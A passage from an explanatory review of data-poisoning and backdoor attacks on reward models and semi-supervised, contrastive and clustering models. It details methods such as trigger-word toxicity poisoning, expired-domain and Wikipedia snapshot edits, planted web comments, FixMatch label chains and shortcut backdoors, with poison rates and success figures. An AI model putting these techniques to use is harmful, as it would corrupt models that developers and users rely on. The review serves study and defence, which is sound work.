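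The paper's abstract reports toxicity "up to two times higher" when 1% of prompts are crafted. The detailed results for Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model vary much more than that. The table shows how much toxicity increases when a prompt contains the trigger word, compared with prompts to the same model that lack it.

| Crafted share of prompts | Selected prompts | Generated prompts |
|---|---|---|
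| 1% | 26.5% | 226.9% |
| 5% | 7.6% | 36.2% |
| 10% | 39.6% | 37.1% |
| 20% | 157.4% | 79.4% |
| 50% | 50.4% | 56.4% |

The largest increase, 227%, is from 0.078 to 0.254 on a scale from 0 to 1. All ten results changed in the same direction, and the model before training showed no such increase. But more poison should usually have a larger effect, and here 1% of generated prompts had a larger effect than 50% did. Chen and colleagues give no error margins for these figures, so much of the 227% may be due to chance. The evidence that the effect exists is stronger than the evidence for any particular size.

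This attack leaves the reward model unchanged. Chen and colleagues used ready-made classifiers of hate speech, toxicity or sentiment as reward models, and kept them fixed while the language model trained. The crafted prompts exploited errors that these classifiers already made. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the attack would be harder with a reward model that recognized more toxic answers, or with a language model that refused more of the prompts. Larger reward models trained on preference pairs probably make different mistakes, and an attacker would have to find those mistakes without seeing the models' scores.

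The prompts could still affect a reward model indirectly. If the developer collects new preference pairs from the corrupted language model, honest annotators would mark the toxic answers as losers, which would help correct the error. But if the reward model labels the pairs itself, it could mark the toxic answers as winners, and training on those labels would reinforce the error.

### What the attacker gives up and what they gain

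An attacker who writes an unlabeled pair controls the direction in which it pushes the reward model, but the labeler's choice determines the sign. If the vacuum maker adds an answer praising its product and the labeler picks the other answer, the pair teaches the reward model to give such praise lower scores. An attacker who writes labels avoids this problem because they choose the sign too.

The agreement rates from *Best-of-Venom* give a rough estimate of how many more pairs an attacker needs when they can't write the labels. The estimate assumes that every pair affects the reward model equally. If 80% of the labels favor the attacker and 20% go against, the net effect is 60% of what the attacker would get by writing every label, so the attack needs about 1.7 times as many pairs. With 58% agreement, the net effect is only 16%, and the attack needs about six times as many. The attacker probably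 needs more pairs than this when the reward model labels them itself, because a label it already agrees with changes it less than one that contradicts it.

In return, the attacker works with data that people check less. Baumgärtner and colleagues say that most datasets are too big for anyone to inspect carefully, though they don't measure this. Their claim fits *Skywork-Reward-V2*, where people labeled less than half a percent of 26 million pairs. But labeled data isn't well protected either. Wu and colleagues argue that even manual screening can't reliably find flipped labels, since an odd preference may be sincere. So for an attacker, the main advantage of unlabeled data may be that more people can contribute to it, though that depends on how developers collect it.

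A large pool may not dilute the poison enough to protect the reward model. In Hillel and colleagues' experiment with false financial news, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack. The experiment tested one small model that learned from votes, and the result may not hold for reward models. If it does, the size of the pool matters less to an attacker than whether they can predict the labels.

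## Can an outsider get data into the training pool?

Most poisoning experiments start with an attacker who can already change the dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that an outsider could gain that ability through expired web domains or Wikipedia. Later work looked at comments on ordinary web pages, where success depends on how much planted text survives the developer's filters. There is less evidence about the smaller pools that feed reward models directly.

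### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Many large image datasets are lists of links with captions. Users have to download the pictures from the original websites, which may have changed since the list was made. If a website's domain name has expired, anyone who buys it can put any picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues examined ten such datasets and found that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. Older datasets were easier targets because more of their domains had expired.

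The buyer controls the picture but not the caption, which acts as its label. To test whether that is enough, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model that matches pictures to text. The model gave a chosen picture the attacker's label 60% of the time. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture worked more than 90% of the time. These results are for image models, but they show that an outsider can do damage at a very low poison rate without writing any labels.

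Language models learn from Wikipedia through periodic snapshots. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit made just before a snapshot stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that an attacker who timed edits this way could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a snapshot. The figure ranged from about 1% to 25% across 36 language editions. They made no edits and expect that limits on editing and bans would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

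In response, the maintainers of six of the image datasets now publish a digital fingerprint of each picture, so that a downloader can discard any picture that has changed. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared lacked these fingerprints. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues don't report any change to the snapshots. They searched two of the image datasets for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison them, and found none.

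### Comments on ordinary web pages

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus, while 97% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied whether an attacker could get text into the Common Crawl portion by commenting on other people's websites. They simulated the attack on pages that Common Crawl had already saved, so they posted nothing on real sites. They replaced the comments with planted text averaging 37.5 words and ran the pages through the steps that turn web pages into training data.

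Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

$$P(\text{included}) = \underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{text is extracted}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes filters}} \approx 0.0013$$

- **The page has comments.** Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages and found comments on 3.4% of them.
- **The comment survives text extraction.** Developers use software to separate a page's main text from menus and other clutter. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments.
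- **The page survives filtering.** Simple rules on length, repetition and the like passed 28.8% of the pages. A filter for English passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what remained, which leaves 5.5%.

The filters judge whole pages, so a comment's survival depends largely on the page around it. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, which Graf and colleagues don't consider significantly different from the rate for pages with planted comments. They also had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival.

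The overall estimate is about 0.13% of pages, twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, but that is for an attacker who tries every page in the archive. A smaller target is more realistic. Graf and colleagues use 250 documents because an earlier experiment found that about that many could plant a backdoor. At 0.13%, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those have no comments, so the attacker would post only around 6,300. One release of Common Crawl holds roughly two billion pages, so this is a small campaign by the standards of web spam.

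The first of the three probabilities is probably too high because it counts every page that displays comments, including those that require an account to comment. In a larger sample by Graf and colleagues, only about 23% of the pages with comments had a form open to anyone. Counting only those pages lowers the overall estimate to 0.03% and raises the number of pages to about 820,000. Spam filters and moderators would also remove some comments, and a saved copy of a page doesn't show how many. The crawler also has to return to the page after the comment appears. But an attacker who chose pages carefully might do better than average. The estimate is also based on a single set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

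Graf and colleagues found that buying advertisements doesn't get an outsider's text into the training pool, even though anyone can pay to place ads on thousands of websites. Common Crawl saves a page without running the scripts that load its ads, and they found no text ads among more than a million ad slots in the archive. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most of the ads appeared, but 76% sat in separate frames that text extraction doesn't reach. About 6% of the slots contained readable text, none of it written by an advertiser.

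### What the planted comments did to models

Graf and colleagues also trained models on planted text to see whether it affected them. The text favored one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. They mixed it into the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, then gave the models clean instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. They tested the models on pairs of statements that were identical except for swapped names, and counted how often a model assigned the attacker's version a higher probability. Models trained without the planted text did so 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added, at two poison rates measured in tokens.

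| Parameters | 0.001% of tokens, before tuning | 0.001%, after tuning | 0.1% of tokens, before tuning | 0.1%, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +3.1 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +1.5 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before tuning, the higher poison rate had about the same effect at every size. Tuning then removed more of that effect from the larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, and the two largest kept less than 15%. Each pair of rivals had only 20 test questions, so the two or three points remaining in the largest model may be noise. Ordinary prose is harder to filter out than text with question-and-answer formatting, but when the planted text was ordinary prose, the largest model showed no effect after tuning.

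These experiments used far more poison than 250 comments. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so a poisoning rate of 0.001% is 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length Graf and colleagues simulated. At the same rate, the smallest model trained on only about 500 comments' worth of poison, which may be why its preferences moved less. The estimate of 190,000 pages therefore applies to planting a backdoor, and shifting a model's preferences this way would probably take many more pages.

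Some developers now have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. Graf and colleagues tested this on several kinds of poison. Claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3% of the rewritten documents, compared with 6.7% for a trigger string and 1.2% for passages of random characters. Rewriting is therefore much better at stopping a backdoor with an odd trigger than an opinion written in normal sentences. For a reward model, the opinion may be the greater worry, because the model's purpose is to score some answers above others.

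### Chat logs and preference data

An outsider can add data to some of the smaller pools without relying on a web crawler. *WildChat* (2024) describes a public collection of conversations with two chatbots. Its creators offered the chatbots free to anyone who agreed to share their data. The first full release has about a million conversations. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), users needed no account and did not face the usual usage limits. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar collection, comes from public websites where visitors try out and compare chatbots.

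The review of these logs is mostly about privacy and offensive content. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) explains that WildChat's creators mask personal details, label toxic prompts and remove conversations when users ask. None of these steps checks whether a conversation is sincere, so a polite question about vacuum cleaners would pass even if a vacuum maker wrote it to influence a model.

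*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily conversations and internet addresses late in a newer release of WildChat, and uses only the data from before September 2024 to avoid most of them. One cleaning step removed 3,099 addresses that accounted for 677,000 conversations, more than 200 each on average, and left about 2.5 million conversations. Nothing suggests that this was an attack, but it shows that a few thousand addresses could supply a fifth of a public dataset.

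Prompts alone normally give an attacker little control over a reward model, but some methods also infer feedback from the user's next messages. *WildFeedback* (2024) uses signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction in WildChat conversations to align language models. With a method like this, an attacker can supply labels as well as prompts, because thanking the chatbot for a bad answer works much like a thumbs-up.

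Public preference datasets give an attacker more control, because whoever publishes one chooses the prompts, the answers and the winners. Anyone can upload a dataset to Hugging Face, where Liu and colleagues gathered their pairs. Checks like theirs would catch some false labels, but they leave the text of the pairs unchanged. The attacker's main obstacle is probably getting developers to choose the dataset, since there are many and well-known ones have an advantage.

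The unlabeled pool used for *GRAM-R²* is an even clearer case, because it draws on Stack Exchange, where anyone can post. Other users vote on posts and moderators delete bad ones, which is more review than most web pages get. Stack Exchange has many millions of posts, so most never enter the pool. The developers kept two thirds of the examples in the pool, whereas only 5.5% of the pages in the experiment with planted comments passed the filters.

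It is harder to judge the conversations that companies collect from their own users, the main source of prompts for InstructGPT's reward model. Outsiders can't inspect them, and companies rarely explain how they select or check the ones they train on.

### Attempts to seed the web

The documented campaigns have targeted web text, not chat logs or preference data. The best known is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, concluded that the network's main goal was to influence chatbots, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). NewsGuard also reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions.

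A peer-reviewed audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller effect. The researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots in April 2025 and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, often with a warning. Almost all the citations appeared in answers to narrow questions on which the chatbots could find little else. The researchers attribute the citations to these gaps in reliable coverage, known as data voids, rather than to successful manipulation. They also criticize NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and for counting claims that the chatbots had marked as disinformation.

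Neither figure measures poisoned training data, because a chatbot that searches the web can repeat an article it never trained on. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who invented a ranking of tech reporters by how many hot dogs they can eat. Leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours, too soon for them to have learned it in training. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) traces a false AI search result partly to activists who post misinformation for AI models to pick up.

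More recent studies also point to search. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), commissioned by the Global Disinformation Index, found that two models repeated contested or false Kremlin-aligned claims in about 70% of answers. That is far above the 5% in the earlier audit, but this study asked only about topics with little mainstream coverage. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO research center, examined 18,263 answers about the Latvian election. Assistants cited sources tied to hostile states in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, but the Pravda network made up only 1% of those citations. Most of the rest were openly Russian state media and institutions.

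*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, counted about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. A page's presence in the archive doesn't show that a model trained on it, though DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". The lab couldn't test this for Pravda because the model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, predates most of the articles. The model did complete a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. It reproduced nothing from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from one of that operation's sites. At least one developer now removes the Pravda network's sites before training (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026).

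Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, openly asks website owners to feed faulty computer code to AI crawlers to damage models trained on that code. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes the project's aims but reports no measured effect on any model.

The best evidence that published text can shift a model comes from ordinary state media, which governments produce mainly for human readers. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus, matched material coordinated by the Chinese state. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mention political leaders or institutions. They then further pretrained Llama-2-13b, an older Meta model, on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly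 80% of its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's. The same documents might have less effect if they were scattered through a full corpus instead of added at the end of pretraining.

State media can make up a much larger share of the text in smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media's share of FineWeb, a large open corpus of web text, reached 17.8% for Uyghur. Graf and colleagues expect deliberate poisoning to be easier in such languages too, because there is less other text to dilute it.

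## How do unlabeled examples make a model mislabel itself?

The best evidence that unlabeled data can corrupt a model comes from image classifiers trained by semi-supervised learning. Researchers have demonstrated two main attacks on them. In one, a chain of unlabeled pictures leads the model to give a chosen picture the wrong label. In the other, the model labels the poisoned pictures correctly but learns to rely on a trigger they share. Both attacks work through the model's own pseudo-labels, so they depend on how the model assigns those labels.

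### How FixMatch labels its own data

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, introduced the method that most of these attacks target. At every training step, the classifier handles each unlabeled picture as follows:

1. It guesses a label for a lightly altered copy, such as one shifted a little to the side.
2. It keeps the guess only if it gives that label a probability of at least 0.95.
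3. It trains to give the same label to a heavily distorted copy, such as one with changed colors and a missing patch.

The classifier also trains on the labeled pictures in the ordinary way. The penalty for the unlabeled ones is

$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\,p(\hat{y}_i \mid w(u_i)) \ge 0.95\,\right]\cdot\left(-\log p(\hat{y}_i \mid s(u_i))\right)$$

Here u_i is one of n unlabeled pictures, w(u_i) is a lightly altered copy of it, and s(u_i) is a heavily distorted copy. The label ŷ_i is the one the model finds most probable for the lightly altered copy. The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so pictures below the threshold have no effect. If the model is 97% sure that the lightly altered copy shows a bird but only 50% sure that the distorted copy does, the penalty is 0.69, and training raises the 50%.

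The distorted copies greatly improve accuracy. Sohn and colleagues tested several methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, with only 250 labels. Plain pseudo-labeling, which has a threshold but no heavily distorted copies, misclassified about half of the test pictures. FixMatch misclassified about 5%, and about 11% with just 40 labels, four per class.

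Few guesses pass the threshold early in training, and more pass as the model becomes more confident. FixMatch also makes new guesses at every step, whereas Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling relabels its pool once per round. A label can therefore spread gradually from one picture to another within a single training run.

### A chain of pictures that passes a label along

Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, turned this gradual spread into a targeted attack. Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to label one particular photo of a dog as a bird. Adding the dog photo to the unlabeled pool doesn't achieve this, because the model will probably recognize a dog. So the attacker also adds a series of pictures that lead to the dog photo, the target, from a bird photo in the labeled set, the source. In the simplest version, each picture is a blend of the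 two:

$$x_t = (1 - t)\,x_{\text{source}} + t\,x_{\text{target}}$$

The blend is the bird at t = 0 and the dog at t = 1. At t = 0.25, a pixel with brightness 200 in the bird photo and 100 in the dog photo has brightness 175.

The model soon learns that the source shows a bird, because that photo has a correct label. The next picture in the chain is almost identical, so the model labels it as a bird too. Once the model's confidence passes the threshold, it trains on that label as if a person had supplied it, which makes it more confident about the picture after that. The label spreads along the chain until it reaches the dog. FixMatch learns from 40 labels by the same process, as labels spread between ordinary unlabeled pictures that resemble each other. The attacker adds pictures that let a label spread from one class to another.

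In one attack that Carlini followed through training, the model initially gave every picture in the chain a 10% chance of belonging to the attacker's class, as expected with ten classes. After about ten passes over the data, it assigned the source to that class, and then the pictures nearest to the source. It changed the target's label at around the 80th pass.

### How often the chain works

In the first test, Carlini attacked FixMatch on CIFAR-10 eight times, with a new source and target each time. Seven of the attacks succeeded with 0.1% of the unlabeled examples poisoned, or about 50 pictures. The table shows how many of eight attacks succeeded against FixMatch and two similar methods, MixMatch and UDA, at two poison rates. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers. STL-10 is more realistic because its 100,000 unlabeled pictures come from a slightly different source than its labeled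 ones.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.1% | CIFAR-10, 0.5% | SVHN, 0.1% | SVHN, 0.5% | STL-10, 0.1% | STL-10, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 5 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| UDA | 5 | 8 | 5 | 6 | – | – |
| FixMatch | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

On average, 67% of the attacks succeeded at a poison rate of 0.1%, and 91% succeeded at 0.5%. The poisoned models kept their normal accuracy on other pictures. For comparison, Carlini puts the poison rate for clean-label attacks on fully labeled data at about 1%.

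With only eight attempts per cell, seven successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 47% to almost 100%. Carlini would have preferred more trials, but a single FixMatch run on CIFAR-10 took 20 hours on a graphics processor. The two averages are more reliable because each covers 64 attacks, although the attacks in the table reuse the same pictures across methods.

The seven out of eight may also overstate the attack's success rate a little, because Carlini tried eleven ways of spacing the pictures along the chain and used the best one in the other experiments. At 0.1% poison, the other ten spacings succeeded between zero and five times out of eight. At 0.5%, every spacing succeeded at least six times, so the choice matters much less when the attacker can add more pictures.

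In a larger experiment, Carlini trained 1,600 models, one for each combination of 40 source pictures and 40 target labels. To limit the computation, Carlini halved the unlabeled pool and cut training to a quarter of its usual length. Overall, 51% of the attacks succeeded. The rate was about 85% when the target label was "bird" or "cat", but 25% for "horse". Some source pictures worked for almost any target and others for hardly any. Carlini found no way to tell them apart except by training models on them, which an outsider may not have the resources to do.

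When an attack failed, the label had often spread only part of the way along the chain. In some runs it stopped nine tenths of the way along, because the model's guesses stop changing late in training. For a fixed number of poisoned pictures, one long chain always worked better than several chains to the same target.

### What the attacker has to know

In the tests above, the attacker knew at least one picture in the labeled set. Carlini also tried the attack without this knowledge, at first by linking the target to an arbitrary unlabeled picture of the desired class. The model gave both ends of the chain the same label, but rarely the one the attacker wanted. Some blend in the middle passed the threshold first, and its label, often for an unrelated class, spread in both directions.

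Linking the source to additional pictures made the desired label more likely. With this change and 1% of the unlabeled examples poisoned, all 48 attacks across three methods and two datasets made the model mislabel the target, but only 24 produced the label the attacker had chosen. An attacker who didn't know the labeled data therefore needed about ten times as many poisoned examples and still had less control over the label.

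Knowing the model's starting weights has the opposite effect. The attacker can then search for a picture very close to the target that the starting model already places in the desired class, so the label has to spread over a much shorter distance. In this test, 8 of 10 attacks succeeded at a poison rate of 0.1%. The starting model was already a working classifier, which Carlini had trained on the first half of the unlabeled pictures before poisoning the second half. A developer who starts from a general-purpose public model gives the attacker less information.

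Blended photographs look strange, and a person skimming the pool could discard them without knowing the right label. Carlini therefore also used an image generator to build chains that change one picture into another through more natural-looking intermediate pictures. At a poison rate of 1%, 9 of 10 of these attacks succeeded. Each picture only has to be close enough to the last for the model to treat them alike, so the chain doesn't depend on overlaid pixels.

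### Better methods are easier to poison

Carlini compared seven semi-supervised methods on CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against FixMatch, UDA and MixMatch, the three most accurate. It rarely succeeded against the four older methods, which were only about 60% accurate. To check whether accuracy was the reason, Carlini weakened the three newer methods with a smaller model and less training, so that their accuracy fell to between 70% and 80%. The attack then succeeded less often.

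The likely explanation is that a better method extracts more from unlabeled data, so it spreads both correct labels and the attacker's more effectively. If so, progress in semi-supervised learning makes this problem worse. However, Carlini developed the attack mainly on the newer methods and acknowledges that it may therefore work better on them. The weakened models also trained for fewer steps, which gave the attacker's label less time to spread along the chain, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy.

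More labels also make a model more accurate, but they often made it harder to poison. With 40 labels on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% of the unlabeled examples poisoned, the attack succeeded 5 times out of 8 against both MixMatch and UDA. With 4,000 labels, it succeeded once against MixMatch and twice against UDA. Carlini attributes this to the model having less to guess. A correct label near the chain can stop a wrong label from spreading.

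But the extra labels did not protect FixMatch. The attack succeeded 7 times out of 8 whether the model had 40, 250 or 4,000 labels. On SVHN, 18 of 24 attacks across the three methods succeeded with 40 labels and 16 of 24 with 4,000, a difference that could easily be chance. A developer can't assume that labeling 8% of the data, as in the CIFAR-10 test with 4,000 labels, will prevent the attack.

### A trigger that the model learns as a shortcut

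The chain changes the label of one picture. Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, planted a backdoor instead. Suppose the attacker wants every picture with a certain faint pattern to count as a horse. The attacker adds the pattern to some horse pictures and puts them in the unlabeled pool. Ordinary training then does the rest:

1. The model learns from honest labels what horses look like, and it correctly labels the poisoned pictures as horses.
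2. It trains on those pseudo-labels. Horses differ in color, pose and background, but the pattern is the same every time, which makes it easier to learn.
3. The model comes to treat the pattern itself as the sign of a horse, and labels a truck with the pattern as a horse.

A confidence threshold does not stop this attack, because the model labels the poisoned pictures confidently and correctly. Shejwalkar and colleagues tracked the pseudo-labels during training and found that the model first came to assign the poisoned pictures to the attacker's class, and that the backdoor began to work some time later.

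The table shows the attack success rate in percent, measured on test pictures from other classes. The attacker poisoned 0.2% of all training examples (100 pictures for CIFAR-10), except for UDA on CIFAR-10, where the attacker poisoned 0.1%. ReMixMatch and FlexMatch are two more methods of the same family, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | STL-10 |
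|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 96.8 | 92.8 | 83.7 | 86.2 |
| ReMixMatch | 84.3 | 97.1 | 51.1 | 82.2 |
| UDA | 81.5 | – | 95.5 | 57.1 |
| FixMatch | 88.1 | 91.8 | 97.1 | 92.4 |
| FlexMatch | 87.9 | – | 50.1 | 49.8 |

The attack worked on more than 80% of the pictures in 14 of the 18 combinations, and on about half in the weakest cases. Without poisoning, the success rate was zero throughout. The figures are medians of three to five runs, except for CIFAR-100, where they come from single runs. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by no more than about 1.5 percentage points, and for FixMatch on CIFAR-10 it rose from 91.1% to 93.5%. A developer who tested only ordinary pictures would therefore have seen nothing wrong.

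Shejwalkar and colleagues varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 0.5% of all training examples in three settings, and found that the attack was strongest between about 0.2% and 0.4%. Below that range, there were too few poisoned examples for the model to learn the trigger. Above it, the model assigned some of the poisoned pictures to other classes, so the trigger appeared with several classes and the model didn't link it firmly to any of them.

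The attack also depends on the model recognizing the attacker's class. FixMatch was relatively poor at two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with 72% and 65% accuracy, and the attack was weaker when it targeted either of them. This fits Carlini's finding that more capable models are easier to exploit. More labels did not reliably protect the model against this attack. The success rate stayed above 70% at every size of labeled set that Shejwalkar and colleagues tried, which makes sense because the attack needs the model to label the poisoned pictures correctly.

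### Why earlier backdoor attacks failed

Before designing their own attack, Shejwalkar and colleagues tested several existing attacks on five semi-supervised methods, and almost all of the attacks failed. The failures show what an attacker loses when the model assigns the labels.

DeHiB, the only earlier backdoor attack made for semi-supervised learning, adds the trigger to pictures of many different classes, along with tiny, calculated pixel changes meant to make the model give all of these pictures the attacker's label. FixMatch randomly alters every picture before guessing its label, which ruins the calculated changes. The model then gives the pictures a mixture of labels and ignores the trigger. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded against FixMatch about 1% of the time, or 36% when the attacker also had the labeled data.

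An attack that used a small patch as its trigger got further, because its pictures belonged to the attacker's class and the model labeled them correctly. But the heavy distortions often removed or covered the patch, and the success rate was only about 10%.

Narcissus is a clean-label attack whose trigger consists of calculated pixel changes. It succeeded 99.5% of the time in ordinary supervised training on CIFAR-10, even with heavy distortions, but only about 1% of the time against FixMatch, a semi-supervised method. The poisoned pictures come with the right label in supervised training, but a semi-supervised model has to infer that label, and the calculated changes make this harder. Success rates from labeled data are therefore a poor guide to what an attacker can do with unlabeled data.

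### Why a little confusion helps the attacker

Connor and Emanuele (2022), in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, found that poisoned pictures work better when they are slightly harder for the model to label than the easiest ones. They took 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, or 1% of all training examples, made them harder to recognize to varying degrees, and then added a trigger. They trained FixMatch with 250 labels and repeated each test for five target classes.

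With unaltered pictures, the attack success rate averaged 73.7% but differed widely between classes. Moderate changes to their pixels raised the average to 93.6%, and the rate was high for every class. With strong changes, the attack failed. Blending the pictures with others from different classes gave the same pattern.

Connor and Emanuele attribute this to the labels the model gives the poisoned pictures. The model must give most of them the attacker's label, or it won't link the trigger to that class. But if it can classify all of them by their content, it will rely little on the trigger. A few confusing pictures make it rely on the trigger more, but too many scatter the labels over several classes, so the trigger no longer helps predict the label.

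In one attack on the automobile class, including 25 strongly altered pictures among the 500 made the attack slightly more effective, but including 125 made it fail. An outsider who can't observe the training would find it hard to choose the right mixture, although moderate changes to all the pictures worked without such careful adjustment.

The attack's success rate stayed low for much of the training and then jumped. Once the trigger is a strong enough clue, the model gives the attacker's label even to the confusing pictures, including some it had confidently placed in other classes. It then trains on those labels, which strengthens the clue further. A model checked partway through training could therefore seem clean shortly before the backdoor forms.

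Connor and Emanuele also ran the attack in supervised training, with the correct label attached to every poisoned picture. It succeeded 32.9% of the time with unaltered pictures and 82.6% of the time with moderately altered ones, both lower than against FixMatch, where the model assigns the labels itself. Only strongly altered pictures worked better with labels attached, because the label stayed fixed however confusing the picture became.

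The two backdoor studies differ on how much poison an attacker needs. Connor and Emanuele's attack failed when they poisoned less than 0.6% of all training examples, whereas Shejwalkar and colleagues succeeded with 0.2%. They used different triggers, and Connor and Emanuele trained FixMatch for half as many steps, so the gap is probably due more to the set-up than to any fixed minimum. Both studies found that extra labels don't prevent the attack. Connor and Emanuele's worked with 250, 4,000 and 40,000 labels, though they ran each test only once.

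Their single comparison between methods suggests that hard labels make the attack more likely to succeed. With airplanes as the target class, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time against FixMatch and 59.5% against UDA, which trains on the model's probabilities rather than only its top guess. Shejwalkar and colleagues also had less success against UDA than against FixMatch on all three datasets where they tested both, although the gap was large only on STL-10.

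### Contrastive learning and clustering

Later work extends these attacks to models that don't use pseudo-labels. Contrastive learning trains an encoder, a network that turns each picture into a list of numbers. The encoder learns to give similar lists to two altered views of the same picture and different lists to different pictures. A poisoned encoder can mislead a classifier that someone else later trains on these lists, even if the classifier's own training pictures and labels are clean. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) reviews this growing literature, including attacks that tamper with the model's updates as well as its data.

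The altered views make the attack possible. Training often takes two random crops of each picture. If a poisoned picture has a trigger on one side and a dog on the other, one crop may show the trigger and the other the dog, and the encoder learns to treat the trigger and the dog as similar. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, argue that earlier attacks were weak because the encoder still responded to whatever else was in a picture with the trigger. Their method also trains the encoder to ignore that content. With at most 0.5% of the training pictures poisoned, it raised the attack success rate by 1.2% to 45.9% over earlier attacks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class dataset.

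Much smaller poison rates are enough when the pictures have captions. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with text. Adding three captioned pictures to a dataset of 3 million made the model mislabel a chosen picture 40% of the time. A backdoor took about 300 pictures, or 0.01%, and worked 50% of the time. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, report that attacks at this rate can now succeed almost every time. They also found that the original dataset contained an accidental backdoor, which a popular open model had learned.

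But these attackers write the captions, which *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) compares to controlling labels and considers easier than poisoning pictures alone. The very low rates for CLIP are therefore not evidence of what an attacker could do with purely unlabeled data.

Clustering comes closest to that case, because it sorts pictures into groups without labels at any stage. In *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) added triggers to 10% of the training pictures. On STL-10, the model then grouped 76.5% of ordinary pictures correctly but only 10.4% of those with a trigger, about as good as guessing. The drop was smaller on ImageNet-10, whose classes are more clearly distinct, from 88.4% on ordinary pictures to 73.3% on those with a trigger. The same triggers hardly affected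 a model trained on clean data, so the damage came from the poisoning.

This attack used 10 to 100 times the poison rate of the attacks on FixMatch. In the main experiments, each class also had its own trigger, so the attacker had to know a picture's class before adding one. When Zhou and colleagues poisoned only one class of ImageNet-10, accuracy was 80.5% on pictures with the trigger and 89.3% on ordinary ones.

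## Would the same attacks work on a reward model that labels its own data?

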